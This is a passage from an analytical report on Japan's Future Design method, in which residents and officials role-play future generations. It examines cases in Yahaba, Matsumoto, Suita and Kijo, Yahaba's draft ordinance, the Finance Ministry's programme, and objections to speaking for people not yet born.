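The researchers put most emphasis on what they call "viewpoint sharing". In the last questionnaire, people who said they had thought from the standpoint of the present generation also tended to say they had thought from the standpoint of future generations (r = 0.52), and 14 of the 20 respondents gave both statements the same score. Hara and colleagues conclude that one person can hold both viewpoints without conflict. The four people who scored highest on both were more likely than the low scorers to hold the present generation responsible, to want to pass on what they enjoyed, and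 to expect future people to accept their conclusions.

A simpler explanation is that some people agree readily with statements on questionnaires. They would score high on both viewpoints and on most of the other items, which is roughly the pattern the researchers found. The changes between sessions are also weak evidence. The researchers describe the overall effects as only marginally significant, and one or two of the 33 statements would pass the usual 5 per cent test by chance. Everyone took the roles in the same order, so a third evening of discussion might have had a similar effect even if participants had not imagined themselves in 2050.

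The discussions are more persuasive than the ratings. On the worksheets, people first wrote mostly about buildings and safety, then about quality of life and maintenance costs, and finally about the wider community. One housing group began by proposing to rebuild houses in order of need. When its members imagined themselves as residents of 2050, they preferred to consolidate and renovate the existing houses, and in the last session they proposed combined housing with childcare. These are real changes of approach, though most of the groups' proposals required little of the people making them.

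### From recommendations to the town plan

In 2019, Yahaba used Future Design for the second half of its comprehensive plan, from which its other plans follow. A committee of residents and representatives of local organisations had to approve the method first. Officials showed the committee members a video of earlier participants describing how the role had changed them, then had the members try a short session themselves. Eleven members later joined the residents' workshops.

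Yahaba's *矢巾町フューチャー・デザイン条例案の検討について* (2024), a set of slides on a draft ordinance to make the method permanent, records six sessions between June and August 2019. The 25 participants, 18 men and 7 women, had answered an open call. Masaaki Takahashi, the official in charge, had them discuss the present and the town's history before they took on the future role. He told Ichioka that residents come with things they want to say, and cannot say them if the organisers start with the future.

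Each group produced a picture of the future, but officials doubted that they could merge these into a convincing vision for the whole town, because each picture depended heavily on who was in the group. Instead, they used the groups' 110 recommendations to the people of 2019, which participants voted on. Officials set aside 44 that dealt with individual projects and adopted 55 of the remaining 66, marking the resulting policies with an "FD" symbol in the printed plan.

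Yoshioka reports this as an adoption rate of 83.3 per cent, though it is half of all the recommendations. Officials also dropped ideas that seemed hard to carry out or depended on outside events. This is a sensible way to write a four-year plan, but it may have removed the recommendations that required the most from present residents.

The workshops changed the plan for Yahaba's hot spring. Several inns had closed, leaving only the town-run lodging, and some people thought the town might have to scale back or close the hot spring. Workshop participants argued that future residents would need it. The new plan linked the spring with a park, a campsite and other nearby attractions, and local people have since been working on this. Officials had not expected the role-play to produce this idea. It is unclear whether the plan will help future residents, who may be left with the running costs if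 the resort is unpopular.

For the next plan, which covers 2024 to 2031, the town held only two sessions, in February and March 2023. The 22 participants spoke as people of the present in the first and as people of the future in the second. Takahashi had found six sessions too much of a burden for residents, and the town now usually holds about three. The town's slides give no count of what the 2023 sessions contributed. The plan's performance indicators now include the number of projects that use Future Design workshops. This indicator encourages departments to hold workshops but does not measure whether decisions improve.

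Town staff have also used the method to review existing policy. The University of Osaka's *Future Design Practices*, a list of cases compiled by Hara's research base, describes how 21 staff from nine departments and offices assessed Yahaba's urban master plan in late 2023. Two present-day groups and two imaginary future groups worked separately for three sessions, then paired up and agreed on five improvements. The future groups paid more attention to the risk of labour shortages in the countryside. Reviewing a written plan is harder than imagining a pleasant town, because participants have to say what is wrong with something specific.

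### Matsumoto, Suita and Kijo

Matsumoto, a city of about 240,000 in Nagano Prefecture, used Future Design to discuss a new city hall. Yamaguchi (2020), a city official, traces the project to a proposal from Naoko Nishimura, an economist at Shinshu University. In May 2016, city staff and academics set up a joint study group. Nishimura's *思考への討議効果* (2019) describes a pilot with eight groups of staff in November 2017. The groups first discussed problems in their current workplace. Half then took the role of imaginary future generations, and all eight discussed what the new building should offer and ranked their proposals. In early 2018, about 45 residents, in three present-day and three future groups, went straight to discussing the new building and ranking their proposals.

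*Impact of Future Design on Workshop Participants' Time Preferences*, also by the Matsumoto team, examines whether the workshops changed participants' time preferences, meaning how much less they value a reward because it comes later. Measuring time preferences is more exact than asking people whether they thought about the future. However, someone can become more patient about their own rewards without becoming more generous to people not yet born, so a change in time preference would be only indirect evidence of what Saijo calls futurability.

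Inoue (2020), in *2019年の実践を通じたFD手法開発と時間選好・リスク選好に及ぼす将来世代インパクト*, insists that considering the future from the present differs from thinking as a future person. He wants workshops to include devices that turn participants into imaginary future people "correctly". Clear standards would make workshops easier to compare, but an organiser who decides in advance what a proper future person sounds like may end up measuring how well participants follow directions.

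In Suita, a city in Osaka Prefecture, organisers gave participants more help imagining the future. At the first session, in March 2016, all 32 participants, who included residents, officials, students and academics, took the role of people in 2060. Before listing the city's problems, they discussed what limits society would face by then, a step the Yahaba groups had largely skipped. Their list included maintaining infrastructure, protecting natural resources and producing more food and energy locally. This approach makes it harder for participants to assume that today's problems have disappeared.

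Suita later used the method for renewable energy, its environmental plan and its water supply. *Changes in Perception and the Effects of Personal Attributes in Decision-making* (Hara, Naya and colleagues, 2022) examines the environmental plan, for which residents and staff met four times in 2019. According to the University of Osaka, the results suggest that taking the role of future generations may increase people's sense of crisis and their agreement on shared goals, regardless of how they score on traits such as critical thinking. In fiscal 2022, the city and Hara's laboratory sent a questionnaire about water infrastructure to 2,000 randomly selected households. The questionnaire reaches people who would never volunteer for a workshop, but it doesn't include the discussion that workshops depend on.

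Kijo, a farming town of about 4,500 in Miyazaki Prefecture, is the clearest example of how ideas can be weakened when they are written into a plan. *現代と未来で描くまちづくり* (2025), slides by an official in the town's planning section, describes two sessions held in 2024 for the town's comprehensive plan. Fourteen residents attended the first, and 17 residents and 23 staff attended the second. Local organisations nominated the residents, because nobody had answered the open call. To save money and time, the town skipped the usual discussion of the present.

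The groups imagined vivid places, including a food-supply base full of healthy people, a natural safari park, and a town where Olympians combine farming with other work. Nine young officials then sorted the results into keywords such as "nature", "food", "AI" and "population". The town grouped the keywords, replaced some with words it could use in policy, and arrived at the slogan "Inclusive Town Kijo" and three basic principles. The link from workshop to plan is well documented, but almost any Japanese town could have chosen the same keywords, and the final wording left out most of a future resident's reasons for wanting one thing at the expense of another.

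In the slides, the official asks how to fit workshop results into projects and plans, who should do it, and whether anyone can express a future person's opinion as a number when the town evaluates its work. The official also notes that participants often remain tied to present concerns even after "travelling" to the future, and that attention to future interests may fade in the five or ten years between plans. A smaller exercise in 2022, about the town newsletter, had a more definite result. Participants wanted to keep a paper edition because digital services might fail in a disaster, and in fiscal 2023 the town redesigned the newsletter while also publishing it online.

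Musha (2020), in *2019年の実践を通じたFD手法開発と時間選好・リスク選好に及ぼす将来世代インパクト*, calls this the "exit" problem. He was preparing workshops in Sakuho, a town in Nagano that had lost about 18 per cent of its population in fifteen years and had never created new policies on its own. Musha argues that ordinary workshops often serve to justify decisions already made or to let residents vent their frustration. Future Design workshops could do the same unless a town decides beforehand how it will use the results and why a few dozen participants should have that influence.

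### Who takes part and who evaluates

Even the best recruitment in these cases allowed considerable self-selection. In 2017, Yahaba's organisers invited 1,000 people at random and took the first 26 to accept, 18 of whom were women. An open call in 2019 drew 18 men and 7 women. People who give up several evenings or weekends to discuss public housing probably care more than their neighbours about the town's future. The workshops can show what such people propose when they change roles, but not how the rest of the town would respond.

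Comparisons between roles are also limited because people in a group influence one another, so 25 people in four groups provide closer to four independent observations than 25. When everyone takes both roles in turn, each group can be compared with itself, but the effect of the role is mixed with the effect of having more time and information. The laboratory games can separate these effects by assigning roles at random.

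Most of the evaluation also comes from people with a stake in the method. Hara, one of Future Design's founders, led the research in Yahaba and Suita, and Yoshioka co-wrote the 2017 study while working for the town it examined. Ichioka, who works for a research company, is more independent, but her account relies mainly on an interview with Takahashi, who ran the 2019 workshops. Failures are therefore less likely to be written up, and a town that tried the method once and dropped it may go unrecorded. The findings may still be sound, and Hara himself raised several of the objections to the 2015 sessions.

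Towns have gradually taken over the work from researchers. In 2019 Yahaba's own staff drafted the workshop design and asked researchers for comments, and young officials from other departments acted as facilitators. Officials keep using the method even when they have to do the work themselves, which is a good sign that they find it practical. But town-run workshops rarely include comparison groups or follow-up surveys, so the method becomes harder to evaluate as it spreads. Yahaba's plan containing the 55 adopted recommendations ended in March 2024, and the town could still use its records to check how many it carried out, what they cost, and whether it would have done them anyway.

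## Use by governments and links to longtermist governance

A town holds Future Design workshops only as long as its officials want to, so some supporters would like the law to require officials to consider future generations. These supporters belong to a wider movement for institutions that protect future generations. The movement's best-known success is in Wales, where the Well-being of Future Generations Act of 2015 created a commissioner to look after the interests of people not yet born.

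The philosopher William MacAskill and other longtermists, who make the far future a key moral priority, argue that future people count morally, that there may be enormous numbers of them, and that today's choices can affect how their lives go. People can support a commissioner for future generations or a Future Design workshop without accepting this argument. A resident may think the town shouldn't leave its grandchildren with broken pipes, but rank that below the needs of people alive now. Future Design sessions usually look thirty to fifty years ahead, while longtermists often think in thousands or millions of years.

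### Yahaba's draft ordinance

After moving from the tax section, the head of Yahaba's planning and finance section met Saijo and other researchers and began considering whether the town could adopt its own version of the Welsh law. In slides from September 2024, town officials list what they learned from the law. It pursues well-being and sustainable development together, bases its vision on a national conversation, measures progress with indicators, places duties on public bodies and has a commissioner. Yahaba had no duty to protect future residents. The officials also thought it had no way to resist public opinion that went against those residents' interests.

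The officials concluded that the town could create a commissioner to audit it from the viewpoint of the future, but that the post would not suit Yahaba. It would overlap with the work of the town's existing auditors. Such a small town might also struggle to find a suitable person, who would then face a heavy workload and mental strain. The officials also feared that the commissioner's powers would be so great that the post might exist only on paper. This last worry is less convincing than the staffing problem, because the Welsh commissioner can review public bodies and make recommendations but cannot overrule them.

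The draft instead proposed a Future Design council of up to ten people, whom the mayor would appoint from experts, applicants and others. The council could advise the mayor on policies affecting future residents and on how the town used Future Design. The Future Design Research Center describes the plan as one in which every resident also acts as a commissioner. That description is generous, since the council would have at most ten members, but the draft would require all residents to try to consider future residents' happiness in daily life and cooperate with the town's policies. The town would have to use Future Design or similar methods to reconcile present and future interests, and the mayor would have to consider future residents when drawing up the comprehensive plan.

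Masako Ichihara, of the Research Institute for Humanity and Nature in Kyoto, wrote the first version. Officials then replaced "well-being", an English term they expected people to tire of, with the Japanese word for happiness. They nicknamed the draft after *yanbe*, a local word for getting something just right, like the salt in a dish. The draft defined Future Design as a method that may involve reducing the present generation's benefits or greatly changing its habits. Officials wanted to add *yanbe* to this definition, so that present and future generations would both compromise. Voters would probably accept that more readily, but it involves less sacrifice than Saijo's futurability.

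The draft also grew from a statement of ideals into a set of procedures with 25 articles, which may have hurt its chances. Officials took it to the mayor but did not submit it to the assembly in September 2024. Some people thought it was too specific for an ordinance and that administrative guidelines might have been enough. Officials also wondered whether it had seemed to equate the comprehensive plan with Future Design. When an assembly member asked about Future Design that month, the mayor praised it for getting residents to take the viewpoint of future generations and help make policy, which is a form of public participation that does not need an ordinance.

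In March 2026, Ichioka reported that Yahaba was drafting guidelines to make Future Design a standing part of town government. At the annual Future Design conference that September, Masaaki Takahashi, who ran the 2019 workshops, spoke about efforts to make the method permanent, according to the Canon Institute for Global Studies' programme. A researcher from the University of Tokyo and Keio University also presented Yahaba as a case study in how such institutional change happens.

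Guidelines are easier to adopt than an ordinance, but a later mayor could also drop them more easily. One reason for having an ordinance was to help officials resist voters who want lower charges now, and guidelines would do little for that. The ordinance might not have helped much either, since its council could only have advised and the assembly would have kept the final say.

### The Finance Ministry's programme

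Japan's Finance Ministry has reason to be interested in a method that makes people think about those who will repay public debt. According to the ministry, taxes and other current revenue covered only about two-thirds of spending in the fiscal 2024 budget. Borrowing covered the rest, which the ministry calls a burden on future generations.

Toshiaki Hiromitsu, who worked at the ministry's Policy Research Institute, was studying the method before the ministry adopted it. He ran the experiment on postponing or sharing a public burden, which involved 447 people. In an article for the Japan Economic Foundation, he credits Saijo's work as an inspiration for the experiment. Hiromitsu (2022), in *Consideration of Keys to Solving Problems in Long-Term Fiscal Policy*, explains that he was less interested in designing the right tax than in how a democracy could come to introduce one. He wrote in a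 personal capacity, so his work is not evidence of ministry policy.

The ministry formed a Future Design Group in 2023 and began running workshops with local governments and schools. The group's booklet, first published that April and revised in March 2025, starts with Past Design, in which readers send messages from 2025 to 1970. Soon afterwards, Japan made medical care free for people over 70, and later in the decade it began borrowing routinely to cover its deficits. Readers then imagine 2070. In one example, robots do much of the work, pay has risen and more children are being born. In another, births have kept falling, young people have moved abroad to escape heavy taxes and contributions, and medical care has become a luxury.

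In December 2024 the ministry opened a website with workshop materials and a list of cases. A year later the Japan Research Institute, a private research company, produced a user guide with the ministry's cooperation. The guide describes a 165-minute session for beginners, with 40 minutes for discussing the world and the local area thirty years from now and 20 for composing messages to the present. Participants must speak about the future in the present tense. If someone says that the United Nations' development goals should have been met by 2050, the facilitator is supposed to reply that they have been met and that the world has moved on to new ones. This helps people stay in the role, but it also means the rest of the group has to accept one person's guess as fact and build on it.

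By 12 December 2025, the ministry's website listed ten municipalities that had used the method, according to Ichioka's practical guide. That is less than 1 per cent of Japan's more than 1,700 municipalities. Yoshinori Nakagawa, the developer of Past Design, said of the ministry's work, "Right now it is very minor," in the Research Institute for Humanity and Nature's *Research in Conversation* (2025). He seems to have given the interview before the website opened.

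The most likely benefit to the ministry is a better way to raise the unpopular subject of higher taxes or lower spending. When its officials ask for either, people hear a finance ministry asking for money. In a workshop, residents may make the same request themselves, speaking as people of 2070. The ministry's regional work suggests that it sees this use. Its July 2024 list of ways to help local governments improve their finances included Future Design training on sustainable communities. The July 2026 list describes the method as a way to raise awareness of local finances. The 2026 conference also included a talk on combining the method with public finance lessons at a junior high school.

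An organiser with a stake in the answer could steer participants towards it, but the booklet is not simply an argument for austerity. Its happier version of 2070 depends partly on better childcare support and education, which cost money. Its examples for 1970 include thanks for a universal social security system and criticism for passing on the cost.

Neither the booklet nor the guide names a national budget, tax or law that Future Design has changed. National fiscal policy has meanwhile moved in a direction the ministry's own advisers dislike. In December 2025 its Fiscal System Council urged the government to check the primary balance, a measure of the deficit that leaves out debt payments, every year. Jiji Press's *Japan Govt Urged to Put Weight on Primary Budget Balance* (2025) contrasts this advice with the aggressive spending favoured by Sanae Takaichi's government, which took office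 that October. A few booklets and school visits could hardly have prevented this shift, so it is little evidence of whether the method works. Takaichi's government also appeals to the future. Its economic programme, as presented by Foreign Press Center Japan (2026), promises a strong economy that will turn "present and future anxieties into hope". Someone playing the role of a person in 2070 could thank the government of 2026 for investing or blame it for borrowing, and the role-play alone cannot settle which would be right.

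### The Netherlands, the G7 and the United Nations

Most of what follows about use abroad comes from Saijo's own account on the Future Design Research Center's website. The Scientific Council for Government Policy, which advises the Dutch government and parliament, has held Future Design sessions. Olivier de Vette ran one in 2022 on keeping the Netherlands safe and comfortable to live in until 2060, and later led pilots in Amsterdam on soil and health. Two other Dutch practitioners, Igor Verettas and Rick Koster, have used the method in a 2023–2028 development plan for 15 primary schools in Alkmaar. Saijo does not report any Dutch policy resulting from these sessions.

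In 2022, Saijo and his colleagues also proposed that G7 leaders take the role of leaders in 2050, agree on a vision that included peace, and then discuss what to do now. Think7, the group of research institutes that advises the G7, adopted the proposal, but the G7 did not act on it. For the 2023 summit in Hiroshima, a team including the economist Keiichiro Kobayashi proposed an international system to protect global public goods, a more conventional idea that did not require leaders to role-play.

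Interest at the United Nations is more tentative. Before the UN's 2024 Summit of the Future, Saijo wrote that the UN Foundation, a charity that supports the UN, "seems to be proposing" the method for the summit's preparations. In March 2025 the United Nations University's Centre for Policy Research published a blog post about Future Design. People around the UN have heard of the method, but neither example shows that the UN has used it to make decisions.

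### Links with writers on the long term

Saijo's closest documented links are with people who write about long-term thinking in general. His first citation in the *Future Design Declaration* is to the philosopher Roman Krznaric's *The Good Ancestor* (2020), in a passage inviting readers to design a society that future generations will want to thank. In February 2022, when Saijo still directed the Kochi institute, he, Krznaric and Kobayashi contributed to a magazine issue on how long-term thinking could change the future, published by the Japanese think tank NIRA. In May 2024, the School of International Futures, a foresight organisation, published *The Promise of Future Design*, an introduction to the method by Suzette Brooks Masters and Karthick Ramakrishnan.

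The link with longtermism is weaker. In the *Declaration*, Saijo cites MacAskill's 2022 *Foreign Affairs* article "The Beginning of History", on how humanity might survive an era of catastrophic risk. Before citing it, he notes that our species is about 300,000 years old and that mammal species last about a million years, and he compares humanity to a 30-year-old with another 70 years to live. He writes that history has barely begun, yet people may erase their own future. This view of time is longtermist, but elsewhere Saijo distinguishes his own idea from longtermism. The citation does not show any tie to effective altruism, the movement MacAskill helped to found.

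Kobayashi considers a more distant future than Saijo usually does. In *The Challenges Ahead for "Future Design" Studies* (2018), he argues that people will make sacrifices for strangers only if they feel they are contributing to something permanent, because they want a connection with something that outlives them. He proposes human reason enhanced by artificial intelligence, which might keep progressing forever. People would then reduce debt and emissions to help human reason flourish. He chose this belief partly because science cannot refute it for now, but that is a weak argument for adopting it, and most residents of Yahaba would probably be more motivated by concern for their grandchildren.

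### Can anyone speak for future people?

The main objection to Future Design is that participants do not know what future people will want and have no authority to speak for them. Kobayashi, a former official at Japan's economy ministry who later advised on Yahaba's draft ordinance, supports the method but took the objection seriously. He asked whether a "Ministry of the Future" staffed entirely by present-day people would serve future people, and whether a democracy could justify creating one.

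Participants already raise the complaint about knowledge when they tell organisers that they cannot imagine the future. Ichioka answers that a precise or likely picture of the future matters less than a sense that time passes and that future people are real. She adds that too much information could steer participants. This is a reasonable defence of the workshop as an exercise in concern for others, but if the picture does not have to be accurate, a town cannot treat the resulting advice as evidence of what people in 2060 will want.

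The Finance Ministry's exercise for 1970 shows a further difficulty, which is that members of a future generation can disagree with one another. People today are the future generation of 1970 and know what happened, yet they still disagree about whether to thank their predecessors for the welfare system or complain about its cost. There is no reason to expect the people of 2070 to agree either. Nakagawa accepts that disagreement will continue and would like to see the method used in parliament. "Let's conflict with each other from the future generations' perspective," he suggests. This aim is more modest than representing future people and easier to defend. Some of future people's interests are also easy to guess, because they will need clean water and a stable climate whatever else they want.

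Kobayashi responds to the worry about staff by suggesting that taking the role may really change people. He compares this with Adam Smith's idea that sympathy shapes behaviour, since someone whose job is to represent future generations earns others' sympathy by doing it well. He also cites interviews that Saijo's team held with participants from Yahaba's imaginary future groups six months after their sessions. They said they still sometimes considered the present and future together, and enjoyed it. But volunteers talking to the organisers are likely to give a favourable account. Even a lasting change would only show that they were sincere, and sincere representatives can still be wrong about what future people need.

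Kobayashi points out that many lawyers and political scientists oppose extra votes for parents because they violate the rule of one person, one vote. A new institution for future people would need a better justification for its authority. He finds one in John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice*, where people choose the rules of their society without knowing what position they will have in it. Kobayashi argues that if they also did not know which generation they would belong to, they would fear being born into the one that suffers most from debt or climate change, and would agree in advance to an institution that protects it.

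The argument supports giving future people some protection, but it does not show that role-play is the right kind. Kobayashi makes the argument conditional on the institution working. It also depends on the worst-off generation being a later one. If economic growth continues, people in 2070 may be richer than people today, and the same reasoning could favour spending more on the present. Rawls did not apply his rule about helping the worst-off to saving between generations, which he treated separately. The argument is therefore stronger for severe and lasting harm, such as a damaged climate, than for public debt in general.

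Workshops that only advise avoid much of this problem. Participants who speak as people of 2060 take no one's vote away if elected officials can reject their advice.

### Imaginary generations and commissioners

An imaginary future generation has no power of its own, and officials decide which of its ideas to keep. The Welsh commissioner has a legal position and can make recommendations that public bodies must answer. Yahaba's council would have fallen between the two, with a legal right to give its opinion but members chosen by the mayor it would have advised.

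A commissioner is also easier to hold to account because the public knows who holds the post and can criticise what that person publishes. The members of an imaginary generation disband after a few hours and are told in the user guide to forget what individuals said. This makes it easier to speak freely, but nobody has to defend the advice a year later. The future people whom both arrangements are meant to serve cannot dismiss a bad commissioner or correct a resident who misjudged them.

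Role-play makes it easier to look far ahead, because organisers can choose any date, while a commissioner has to deal with this year's decisions. But the choice of date affects whose interests participants defend. Kobayashi expects the benefits of repairing public finances to arrive in 30 to 40 years and those of cutting emissions in 50 or 100. A session set thirty years ahead, the default in the beginners' guide, therefore suits debt better than climate change. A later date would include more of the people who benefit from climate policy, but participants would know even less about those people's lives. A commissioner stays in office after a workshop ends and can check whether anyone acted on the advice.

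The two approaches can be combined. Ichihara has run Future Design at the Welsh commissioner's office in Cardiff, and Jane Davidson, who proposed the Welsh law as a minister, gave a keynote at the 2025 Future Design conference. A commissioner could ask public bodies to hold Future Design sessions before major decisions and to publish their reasons for rejecting any advice. The commissioner could then follow up the workshops' proposals, and would hear from more people than one office can employ.
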